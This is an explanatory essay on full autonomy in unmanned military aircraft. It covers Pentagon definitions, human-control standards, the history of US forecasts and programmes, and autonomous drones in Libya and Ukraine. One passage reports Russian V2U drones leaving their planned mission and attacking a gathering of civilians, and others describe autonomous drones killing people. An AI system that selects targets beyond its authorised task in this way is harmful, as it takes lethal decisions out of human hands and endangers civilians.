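# Full autonomy in unmanned military aircraft: when it may come, whether ethics delays it, and what human control remains

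## What full autonomy means in a military aircraft

Unmanned military aircraft have no crew on board and range from small attack drones to jets the size of a fighter. People on the ground or in another aircraft still make the important decisions for most of them, over a radio or satellite link. Full autonomy would remove the most important of those decisions, because a fully autonomous aircraft is able and permitted to select and attack targets after launch with no further human decision. Governments, armed forces, philosophers and campaigners disagree about when such aircraft will be common, whether ethical objections will or should delay them, and how much control people should keep.

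Part of the disagreement over full autonomy is about what the term means. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that does everything itself. A few pages later, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" has a more demanding meaning in the first.

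### Flying, carrying out a mission, attacking

Flight autonomy is software that takes off, steers, avoids collisions and lands. Mission autonomy is software that turns a commander's task into tactics, such as working out how to search an assigned area or moving the aircraft into a firing position. Attack autonomy, which is separate from both, is software that selects a target and uses force against it without a person choosing that target.

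An aircraft can have a great deal of the first two and none of the last. The reverse also happens. Since 1980, the US Navy's crewed ships have carried the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, it engages threats faster than a sailor could. An empty cockpit therefore doesn't show whether a person or a machine chooses the target. The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, follows the same logic. It covers armed platforms even when people are on board, and excludes unarmed aircraft, however well they fly themselves.

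Military aircraft have long flown without a pilot on board, and software now does more and more of the flying. Most of the dispute is about the attack rather than the flying. Suppose an air force sends an armed aircraft to find and destroy a missile launcher behind enemy lines. The table shows, in simplified form, what each kind of aircraft leaves to a person on this mission. The middle column assumes an aircraft with good flight and mission software whose targets a person still selects.

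| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Semi-autonomous aircraft | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | A pilot flies it off the ground | A person orders the launch | A commander orders the launch and fixes the task: what to attack, where, for how long |
| Transit | The pilot steers and navigates | A person can change the route | Nothing |
| Search | An operator watches the camera feed | A person sets the area; software scans it and flags likely targets | Nothing |
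| Identification | The operator judges what the object is | The operator checks the software's suggestion | Nothing |
| Decision to fire | A commander or operator decides, and the operator releases the weapon | The operator selects the target; software may time the shot and guide the weapon | Nothing, unless a supervisor has kept a veto |
| Return | The pilot flies it home and lands it | A person steps in if something goes wrong | Nothing |

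A loitering munition, a drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting its target, has no last row.

The tasks in the left-hand column require several people. Bondar and Mande at CSIS count three to six in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. They include the pilot, somebody watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Every task in that column also depends on the link, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most such drones crash or drift off course. Flight autonomy solves part of this problem, because the aircraft can keep flying and find its way home, but it does not change the row marked "decision to fire". If the person who must select the target cannot be reached, the aircraft has to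 either abandon the attack or carry it out alone. This is the practical reason why better flying software keeps raising the question of autonomous attack.

In the right-hand column, the human decisions have mostly moved to the top. A person still decides whether to attack, what sort of target to attack and within what limits, but nobody decides at the time that this particular vehicle is the launcher. The ethical argument is about how much the loss of that last decision matters.

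### The Pentagon's three categories

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapon systems entirely by who selects the target. The definitions below come from the January 2023 text, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but it is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. In the glossary, "target selection" means only identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Spotting a tank therefore does not count as selecting it unless it is also marked for attack.

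Writers outside the Pentagon more often describe autonomy by where a person stands in relation to a loop of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can only veto it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it after launch. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. That leaves "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

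The match is useful but loose, in two ways that matter for aircraft. First, the Pentagon counts an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. A general who promises that a human will always be "on the loop" has therefore promised an autonomous weapon that a human can stop, which is less human control than many listeners will have understood. Second, the supervisor can stop the weapon only while the communications link works. If the enemy jams the signal, the supervisor is out of the loop until it comes back.

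The semi-autonomous category is the other misfit, because it is wider than "a person approves each attack". Under the Department of Defense definition, the operator must decide which targets to engage, but the weapon's software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon over the last stretch of its flight (terminal guidance). One decision can also cover a group of targets, so an operator who selects a column of ten tanks need not approve ten separate attacks.

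The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that it suggests continuous human oversight that even ordinary weapons lack, since nobody supervises a homing missile after it is fired. That is a fair point about missiles, but the loop terms are worth keeping because they draw attention to whether anybody could still stop the attack after launch, which the Pentagon's categories can hide.

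### A formation of tanks that scatters

The semi-autonomous category depends on the phrase "specific target group". The glossary defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. Six particular tanks by a river would qualify. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not, so a weapon that hunts for any tank of that model is autonomous. The distinction matters because many autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials that semi-autonomous ones do not.

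Tan's example shows how the distinction can disappear during a single flight. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for the individual tanks.

If the software could tell the tanks the operator selected from others nearby, for example because it had tracked them continuously since the sighting, the operator's selection would plausibly still hold wherever they had driven. If it can recognise only the model, it is in effect attacking any tank of that type within a given area, which the glossary expressly rules out as a specific target group. The drones would then have left the brigade as semi-autonomous weapons and become autonomous ones on the way, with no change to their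 hardware or orders.

Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this elsewhere. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that fit what the commander and operator intended, and to break off or get further input from an operator if they cannot. For the scattered tanks, this would mean contacting an operator, or breaking off if the link is down. But whether the limits have been reached depends on the commander's intention. A commander who wanted the tanks destroyed as a formation would presumably want the drones to stop, while one who wanted no tanks left in the valley would not. The second intention describes an autonomous attack. Tan adds in Just Security that if the drones then hit something in breach of the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

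Older weapons raise a milder version of the same difficulty. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles, and missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, as semi-autonomous, although their seekers pick up the target without help. It justifies this on the grounds that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only targets a person has selected are in view when the seeker switches on. That is more plausible for a missile in the air for a minute than for a drone that arrives long after anyone last saw its target. An aircraft that can wait and search for longer must do more of the selecting itself.

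### The same aircraft in two categories

A weapon's category can depend on what it is permitted to do, as well as on tactics. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can, by Tan's account, recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". On that description they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Operated that way, it is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop. This is a company's account of its own product, so it shows how the same drone can fit either category, but not how any army has used it.

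Horowitz makes the same point about a larger aircraft, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an unmanned jet the US Air Force intends to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The version now in development flies and does much else autonomously, while a human pilot flying with it oversees the use of force. Horowitz then imagines a second generation with updated and tested software, which a commander authorises to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. It launches missiles at bombers as it identifies them. "Enemy bombers" is a class of target, so this later aircraft would be an autonomous weapon system. It differs from the first version in its software and in what the commander has authorised, neither of which is visible from the outside.

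The Pentagon's rules partly address this. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes goes into the stricter category when officials decide whether it needs senior review, and commanders may use a weapon only in the way its approval covers. But a government can change these rules much faster than it can build an aircraft, so the definition of full autonomy has to include both capability and permission. If an aircraft can already choose its own targets, a government can make it fully autonomous with a single decision to permit it. Permitting this before the aircraft can do it reliably would mainly endanger the aircraft's owners.

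Bondar and Mande argue that people now apply the definition to the wrong object, the drone or munition, when the choice of target may move to the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets to many aircraft at once. An aircraft in such a network might attack only its assigned targets and so appear to be following orders, although no person chose those targets. Read strictly, the existing wording already covers this case, because a semi-autonomous weapon needs a target selected by an *operator*, which the glossary defines as a person. But someone who examined only the aircraft would not see that software had selected the target.

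### Two standards of human control

Categories describe what a weapon does. They leave open how much human involvement is enough, and on that question two phrases compete.

Many states and campaigners favour "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that dozens of countries had expressed interest in a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without it. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it essentially requires that people control an attack enough to make a real difference. A person who presses "approve" without time to look would not meet that requirement. Supporters have not agreed on whether a person must choose each target or only set tight limits on place, time and type of target.

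The US directive requires designers to build weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. It does not require anyone to approve each attack. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. Horowitz interprets the standard as an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it.

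Horowitz's example of a missile shows the difference. A commander authorises an attack in airspace where radios do not work. An operator launches the missile, which switches on its seeker, finds an aircraft with image-recognition software and destroys it. Nobody can call the missile back after launch. Horowitz holds that the commander and the operator each meet the American standard. A supporter of meaningful human control might reply that no person chose the aircraft that was hit, and that deciding to launch is different from controlling what follows.

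Washington has consistently opposed the rival phrase, arguing that it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. This is a good argument against reading "control" as steering the weapon until impact. It is weaker against the demand that a person choose the target, because a pilot who drops an unguided bomb cannot steer it afterwards but has usually chosen what to aim at. The American phrase is also weak, because "appropriate" sets no minimum. In 2026 the drafters of a Senate defence bill used the phrase in proposed limits on planning attacks with AI but did not specify what the judgment would consist of, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported.

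Some governments combine the two sides' terms. British doctrine, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which pairs the campaigners' word "control" with a term close to the Pentagon's "appropriate". A country's choice of phrase is therefore a poor guide to what its aircraft are allowed to do.

It is more informative to ask three questions about a particular forecast, war, set of rules or aircraft programme. First, when did people expect autonomy, and did they mean flying or attacking? Second, what held it back: moral objection, law, money, unreliable technology, or commanders who did not want it? Third, what control did a person keep, at which step of the mission, and did that person have enough time and information to refuse?

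## The US Air Force's 2009 forecast to 2047, and how such forecasts have fared

In 2009 the US Air Force drew up a plan for its unmanned aircraft that ran to 2047 and ended in full autonomy. Its civilian head, Michael Donley, and its top general, Norton Schwartz, approved the plan on 23 June, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The Air Force attached a condition to the part about attacking, but within weeks the press had turned the plan into a flat prediction, as in Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009). The plan also gave dates for intermediate steps, so some of it can already be checked.

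### Four stages, with attack in the last

The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) has four stages. Their dates are in US fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal years | Aim | What the Air Force expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Get more out of existing drones | One pilot handling several aircraft in transit; automatic take-off and landing |
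| 2010–15 | Speed up development | Standard interfaces, so that companies can swap sensors, weapons and software |
| 2015–25 | Fly anywhere other aircraft fly | Collision avoidance; formations of crewed and unmanned aircraft |
| 2025–47 | Full autonomy | Automatic refuelling in flight, maintenance by machines, swarms, hypersonic flight, automatic target engagement |

Machines engage targets by themselves only in the last stage. The earlier stages are mostly about flying, purchasing and access to civilian airspace. By 2020 the Air Force also hoped to have a medium-sized aircraft with interchangeable payloads, which would take off and land by itself and accompany crewed aircraft as a "loyal wingman". Later versions would attack in swarms under one pilot and eventually take on air defence and strategic bombing.

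The main argument for autonomy was speed. Military planners describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the Air Force expected that by 2047 computers would complete the loop in micro- or nanoseconds. People would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they could override the machines at any moment. What the Air Force called full autonomy in 2009 was therefore close to what the Pentagon now calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. But nobody can veto a decision that takes a microsecond, so in a fast engagement a supervisor could at best prevent the next attack.

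### The condition on lethal decisions

The US Air Force wrote that permission for machines to make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". These questions were whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to set. It wanted leaders to discuss them in the near term, so that the answers would guide the technology as it developed. Even if leaders gave permission, commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission.

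The condition reappears in the description of the final stage, where artificial intelligence enables complex decisions "assuming legal and policy decisions allow". Elsewhere the planners advised keeping crewed aircraft able to hit strategic targets, in case the enemy cut the data links or the political will for autonomous strikes was missing. The planners were roughly forecasting that the technology for autonomous attack would arrive between 2025 and 2047. They did not predict whether politicians would permit its use, so the forecast would not be wrong if permission never came.

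The planners put attack last for technical as well as ethical reasons. Target-recognition software in 2009 mostly compared sensor readings with stored templates. It slowed as the number of target types grew, and much of it could recognise only military equipment. The planners expected enemies to find ways round it, and concluded that autonomous targeting would need software that could learn.

They also assumed, with much less discussion, that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford it. The second assumption was already doubtful, because three years earlier the Air Force had given up its most advanced unmanned strike aircraft.

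### What the X-45 and X-47 could do

That aircraft was Boeing's X-45A, a kite-shaped stealth jet that the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing in 1999. They meant it to lead to an aircraft that would destroy the radars and missile launchers protecting enemy airspace, one of the most dangerous jobs for a pilot. The X-45A first flew in May 2002.

In April 2004 an X-45A dropped an inert 250-pound bomb from 35,000 feet on a test range in California, and it landed within a few feet of the target. According to DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004), the human operator confirmed the target, armed the weapon and cleared the aircraft to release it. The aircraft then determined when it was in range, opened its bay doors and released the bomb. The Pentagon would now call this a semi-autonomous attack.

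A more ambitious test followed on 4 February 2005. Boeing's test director told a reporter that the two jets "were autonomous from the get-go", and the Los Angeles Times' *Autonomous Unmanned Boeing Jets ‘Attack’ Targets* presented the flight as the first in which an aircraft controlled solely by its own computers took off and attacked ground targets. However, the Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight* reports that a pilot on the ground authorised the attack. When a target appeared, the two aircraft compared their positions, fuel and imaginary weapons to decide which should attack, and one turned towards the target before the pilot gave approval.

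The two accounts are compatible if "autonomous" covers the flying and the tactics. The X-45A had flight autonomy and a fair amount of mission autonomy, but a person decided whether to fire, even at the end of the test programme. According to Boeing's announcement of the last exercise, reprinted in Space War's *Two Boeing X-45As Complete Graduation Combat Demonstration* (2005), the pilot intervened twice. The software chose a route through a 30-by-60-mile combat area, and the pilot approved it. The jets then dodged an unexpected simulated missile site and selected which of them should attack, but waited for the pilot's authorisation before striking.

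The Navy had a parallel project, for which Northrop Grumman built the X-47A on its own initiative and flew it in February 2003. At that stage the Navy wanted something more modest, an unmanned aircraft that would slip into defended airspace and find targets for crewed aircraft to attack.

### How the joint programme ended

In 2003 the Pentagon merged the two projects into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme, or J-UCAS. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) is an account of the programme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO, the joint office planned to spend $5 billion on six larger demonstrators, and the services would decide in 2010 whether to develop aircraft for actual use. In December 2004 the Pentagon cut $1.1 billion from the plan and told DARPA to hand leadership to the Air Force. These changes delayed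 the programme by about 19 months and pushed the decision back to fiscal 2012.

A year later the Pentagon ordered the programme to split into a classified Air Force project and a Navy one, according to the US Navy's *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV) Adv Cp / Proto Dev* (2006). The defence review of February 2006 confirmed the end of J-UCAS. The official reason, given in the US Air Force's budget document *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (2006), was that the Pentagon wanted to give commanders systems they could fight with, and J-UCAS "does not directly deliver a combat capability". The Air Force would concentrate on a new long-range strike aircraft, while the Navy would show that a stealthy unmanned jet could operate from a carrier.

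This explanation is a little thin, because no demonstration programme delivers a combat capability directly, but it does show what the Air Force preferred. The Pentagon moved $1.83 billion of planned spending for 2007–11 to the Navy's project rather than simply keeping the savings. A shortage of money had slowed J-UCAS in 2004, but the programme seems to have ended more because of a choice between missions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We’ll Meet Again, J-UCAS* reported that Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne thought his service might come back if the Navy's aircraft worked.

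### The X-47B, and a strike aircraft that became a tanker

The Navy's aircraft did achieve flight autonomy, though late. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *UCAS—Navy Style* reports that the $635.8 million contract for the X-47B, a larger successor to the X-47A, called for a first flight in late 2009 and carrier trials in late 2011. The X-47B first flew in 2011, made its first arrested landing on a carrier in July 2013 and later refuelled autonomously in the air.

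The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) describes how the Navy changed its plans for UCLASS, the aircraft meant to bring the X-47B's technology into the fleet. In 2011 senior officers approved it as a surveillance and precision-strike aircraft able to survive in defended airspace. In December 2012 they rewrote the requirement to make affordability the top priority, with a ceiling of $150 million for the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going 600 nautical miles out. The new version would have only a light strike capability and would operate mainly where it was unlikely to come under fire. The Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, Dyke Weatherington, attributed the change to the budget.

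Delays followed, and GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* put the earliest operational use in fiscal 2022 or 2023. In February 2016, the Pentagon removed UCLASS from its budget and replaced it with an unmanned tanker, later named the MQ-25, to refuel the carrier's crewed aircraft.

### Money, mission, culture or ethics

In *Innovation Lost*, Turner and Wickert, two Air Force authors at the National Defense University, blamed the Navy's culture. They considered three reasons why a military innovation might fail: the technology may not work, nobody may have planned the step from research to purchase, or the organisation may prefer what it already does. They ruled out the first two because the X-47B had flown and UCLASS had an approved requirement and backing in Congress. That left resistance from a service built around crewed fighters.

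Some of their evidence is good. For 2016, Congress gave UCLASS more than twice the money the Navy had requested and told the Navy to build an aircraft that could penetrate defended airspace, but the Navy still did not want one. The budget that ended UCLASS also included more F/A-18 fighters and faster purchases of the F-35. The Navy did have money for unmanned aircraft, since it planned to spend over $2 billion on the tanker between 2017 and 2021, according to GAO. A stealthy strike drone might have replaced some crewed fighters, while a tanker helps them fly further.

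But the argument works by eliminating other explanations, and cost is not among them. Turner and Wickert themselves estimate that the price ceiling left about $75 million for each aircraft, which would have needed stealth similar to that of much more expensive crewed jets. Extra development money from Congress would not have paid for a fleet. Even Randy Forbes, the congressman who had fought hardest for the strike version, eventually accepted the tanker and cited cost. Most likely, the Navy could not get the aircraft it had first described at the price it had set, and it gave up the strike mission quite readily because its crewed fighters already had that mission.

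Ethics hardly appears in any of this. The budget documents do not mention it, although they are a poor place to look for moral doubts. Turner and Wickert mention it in passing, as a set of problems the Navy would learn to solve by operating such aircraft. The decisions themselves are better evidence. The 2006 review that ended J-UCAS also sped up purchases of the Predator, a remotely piloted drone that was already firing missiles in combat, so the Pentagon had no general reluctance to kill from unmanned aircraft. The X-45A needed a pilot's consent to attack, so anyone who objected only to machines choosing targets had little reason to object to it. Ethical worries may have shaped that design, but they were not among the official reasons for cancelling the aircraft.

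### Other forecasts and their results

The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which looks ahead only to 2038, superseded the Flight Plan in February 2014, less than five years after the plan's approval. The Flight Plan had scheduled the stage of full autonomy to begin in October 2024. The loyal wingman due by 2020 was still in development in 2025, when Horowitz described the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

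Other official forecasts have done no better. GAO lists two from before 2009, though both were strictly goals. Congress wanted a third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory to be unmanned by 2010, and the 2006 defence review aimed for about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force to be unmanned. Such goals get restated as predictions. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (Weatherington, 2006), a Pentagon briefing from July 2006, stated that the 45 percent "will be" unmanned.

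Ray Mabus, the Navy Secretary from 2009 to 2017, made two more forecasts. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as writing in January 2014 that UCLASS would end up as an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in defended airspace. In April 2015 he said that the F-35 should be, and almost certainly would be, the last crewed strike fighter his department would ever buy. The budget with the tanker and the additional crewed fighters came less than a year later.

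| Who | When | What they predicted or aimed for | Function | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Act for fiscal 2001 | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 | Flying without a crew | Missed; only demonstrators existed |
| Pentagon defence review | February 2006 | About 45 percent of the future long-range strike force unmanned | Flying without a crew | No date, so no score; the Air Force's new bomber, the B-21, has a crew |
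| US Navy | February 2006 | A stealthy, "autonomous capable" carrier aircraft for surveillance in service in fiscal 2018 | Flying and surveillance | Missed; the Navy never bought it |
| US Air Force | May 2009 | Full autonomy between fiscal 2025 and 2047, if leaders permit lethal decisions | Flying, maintenance and attacking together | Open |
| Ray Mabus, Navy Secretary | January 2014 | UCLASS to become an autonomous precision-strike aircraft | Unclear | No date; cancelled in 2016 |
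| Ray Mabus, Navy Secretary | April 2015 | The F-35 almost certainly the Navy's last crewed strike fighter | Flying without a crew | Open, but the Navy has been planning a crewed successor |
| Turner and Wickert | 2016 | The strike aircraft first planned as UCLASS perhaps within reach in two decades | Unclear | Open until about 2036 |

Engineers met the forecasts in the X-47B contract less than two years late, whereas predictions of what the services would buy were wrong altogether. Turner and Wickert suggest a reason. A 2005 Pentagon roadmap had assumed that unmanned aircraft would improve about as fast as computer processing power, which, they argue, implied an investment comparable to that in the F-35. That investment went to the F-35 itself. Computing power was a reasonable guide to what software would be able to do, but not to what the Air Force and Navy would choose to pay for.

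### Why most of these forecasts cannot be scored

The two entries marked "unclear" in the table are the ones closest to the question of autonomous attack. Suppose the Navy had bought the aircraft Mabus described in 2014, and that it found its own way to a target a sailor on the carrier had selected. Without getting any facts wrong, Mabus could have claimed success because the aircraft was autonomous and made precision strikes, and a critic could have called it a failure because the aircraft did not autonomously decide to strike.

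If someone had predicted in 2000 that an unmanned jet would carry out an autonomous attack within five years, the X-45A flight of February 2005 would have fulfilled the prediction as Boeing described the flight, but not as the Air Force did. Officials used "autonomous" just as freely for aircraft that were not meant to attack. In 2006, the US Navy applied the word to a surveillance aircraft, and GAO applied it to software that would let groups of unmanned aircraft fly in a coordinated way.

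Jeffrey Caton, writing for the US Army War College, argued that a system's autonomy varies with the mission and the circumstances. The X-45A suggests he is right. If so, a forecast that "autonomous aircraft" will arrive by some year can be true of an aircraft while it flies to the target and false once it gets there.

The 2009 plan has this problem in its final stage, which groups automatic refuelling with automatic target engagement. The X-47B refuelled autonomously in a demonstration about a decade before that stage was due to begin. Automatic target engagement has not followed in a jet of that size, although some small drones in current wars can already attack without an operator. The Air Force was too cautious about refuelling and small drones, and possibly too optimistic about large ones, so a single verdict on the whole stage would not be informative.

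More recent writers separate the functions better. Horowitz's 2025 example, a later Collaborative Combat Aircraft that picks out enemy bombers for itself, is plainly about attacking, but he offers it as an illustration, not a prediction. None of the forecasts in the table is specific enough to be scored, which would require naming the function, the kind of aircraft, the permission and the date. One example would be that by 2035 the US Air Force will have authorised at least one squadron of unmanned jets to attack a class of target without an operator selecting each one.

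## Drones in current wars that can attack without an operator

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system has no minimum size, and the first aircraft to meet it were small loitering munitions rather than jets. Israel has had one since the early 1990s. Russia has probably used at least one type against Ukraine since 2025, and Ukraine has tested its own. With many more drones in that war, a person chooses the target and the drone flies only the last stretch by itself. News reports often call both kinds of drone autonomous.

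| Drone | What a person decides | What the software decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel), since the 1990s | Where and when to launch, and which radar signals to look for | Which radar to attack | Good on what it can do |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) in Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | A UN panel's claim and the maker's denial |
| V2U (Russia), since 2025 | The route or area, and probably the kinds of target | Probably which object to attack | Captured drones, examined by Ukrainians |
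| Molniya with an AI computer (Russia), 2026 | The site, such as a petrol station | Which object at the site to hit | Wreckage and code, examined by Ukrainians |
| Drones with terminal guidance (both sides) | The target | How to steer into it | Good in general, weaker for single attacks |

### Harpy, the radar hunter

A crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It circles there until its receiver picks up a matching signal, then dives on the transmitter. Nobody selects the particular radar, so Tan, writing in Just Security, considers the Harpy arguably an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. Its manufacturer sells it for this purpose, so its capability is hardly in dispute.

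The Harpy's task is fairly easy because a military radar broadcasts a distinctive signal and few civilians own anything similar. The drone therefore needs no camera and no software that can tell a lorry from a bus. But it also cannot detect what is next to the radar, and a transmitter on the roof of a hospital gives off the same signal as one in an empty field.

### The Kargu-2 and one paragraph from the United Nations

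In 2021 the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, became widely known as perhaps the first drone to have hunted people on its own. The claim is based on a UN panel's description of fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of Libya's UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's statement that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2".

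The "or" leaves open which aircraft attacked whom. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and called this "fire, forget and find". A drone can attack without a data link either because an operator has already locked it on to a truck or because it looks for trucks itself. The word "find" suggests that these weapons looked for their own targets, but the passage describes no particular attack in which this happened. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

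STM disputes that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. But according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, the company had described a drone that used machine learning to select and engage targets. Companies have reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to play it down after the UN has linked their product to the hunting of people, so neither statement is strong evidence of what happened outside Tripoli.

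### The V2U and the missing modem

The evidence is better for Russia's V2U, because Ukraine has captured examples. This winged drone carries a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions signs of its use from February 2025. In June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, as Kohanets reported in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. The agency also said that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) identifies its computer as a Jetson Orin, a small commercial module from the American company Nvidia.

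CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the Russian V2U drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could choose their targets or call them off after launch.

The lack of a modem doesn't quite prove that the V2U chooses targets, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The drone's image-recognition software, reportedly a network called YOLOv5, provides most of the missing evidence. CSIS says the software responds to contrast, shape and motion rather than classifying what it detects, which is a little odd because YOLOv5 normally classifies objects. It is therefore hard to know how well a V2U distinguishes an army truck from a delivery van.

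CSIS also recounts that in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This does not prove that the drones chose the target themselves. Drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes another attack, on people at a market, but the entry only classifies press reports.

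Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukrainians, who have the wreckage but also an interest in showing that Russian weapons are indiscriminate. Still, the later finds changed expert opinion. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). CSIS now considers it likely that Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat.

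### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times later reported that the drone had been fully autonomous, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the reasons. It flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read its code and stored terrain images, which by their account showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

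The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the operators had directed the drone towards a specific petrol station, where its software was apparently meant to pick the final target, such as a propane tank. The drone crashed before this happened. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian agency report, adds that it hit a wall and that its debris killed the three people.

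Whether this attack was autonomous by the Pentagon's definition depends on what the operator had selected. If the operator had selected that petrol station and the software chose only where to hit it, the attack was close to semi-autonomous, much like a missile aiming for a tank's weak point. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised in the neighbourhood, it was autonomous. In both cases, nobody could stop it when there were people at the pumps. But a person had decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, and that decision did the most to endanger them.

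### Terminal guidance and Operation Spiderweb

Far more drones have terminal guidance. The operator uses the drone's camera to fly it towards a target, then marks the target on the screen. Software tracks the marked object from one image to the next and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. CSIS found that this software on the standard Molniya follows a moving object that stands out from its background but cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. The operator has to make that distinction. Because a person has selected the target, the Pentagon would call these drones semi-autonomous.

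Ukraine has used similar software widely. One of its more advanced drones is the Bumblebee, built by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of another New York Times investigation, describes drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack without an operator.

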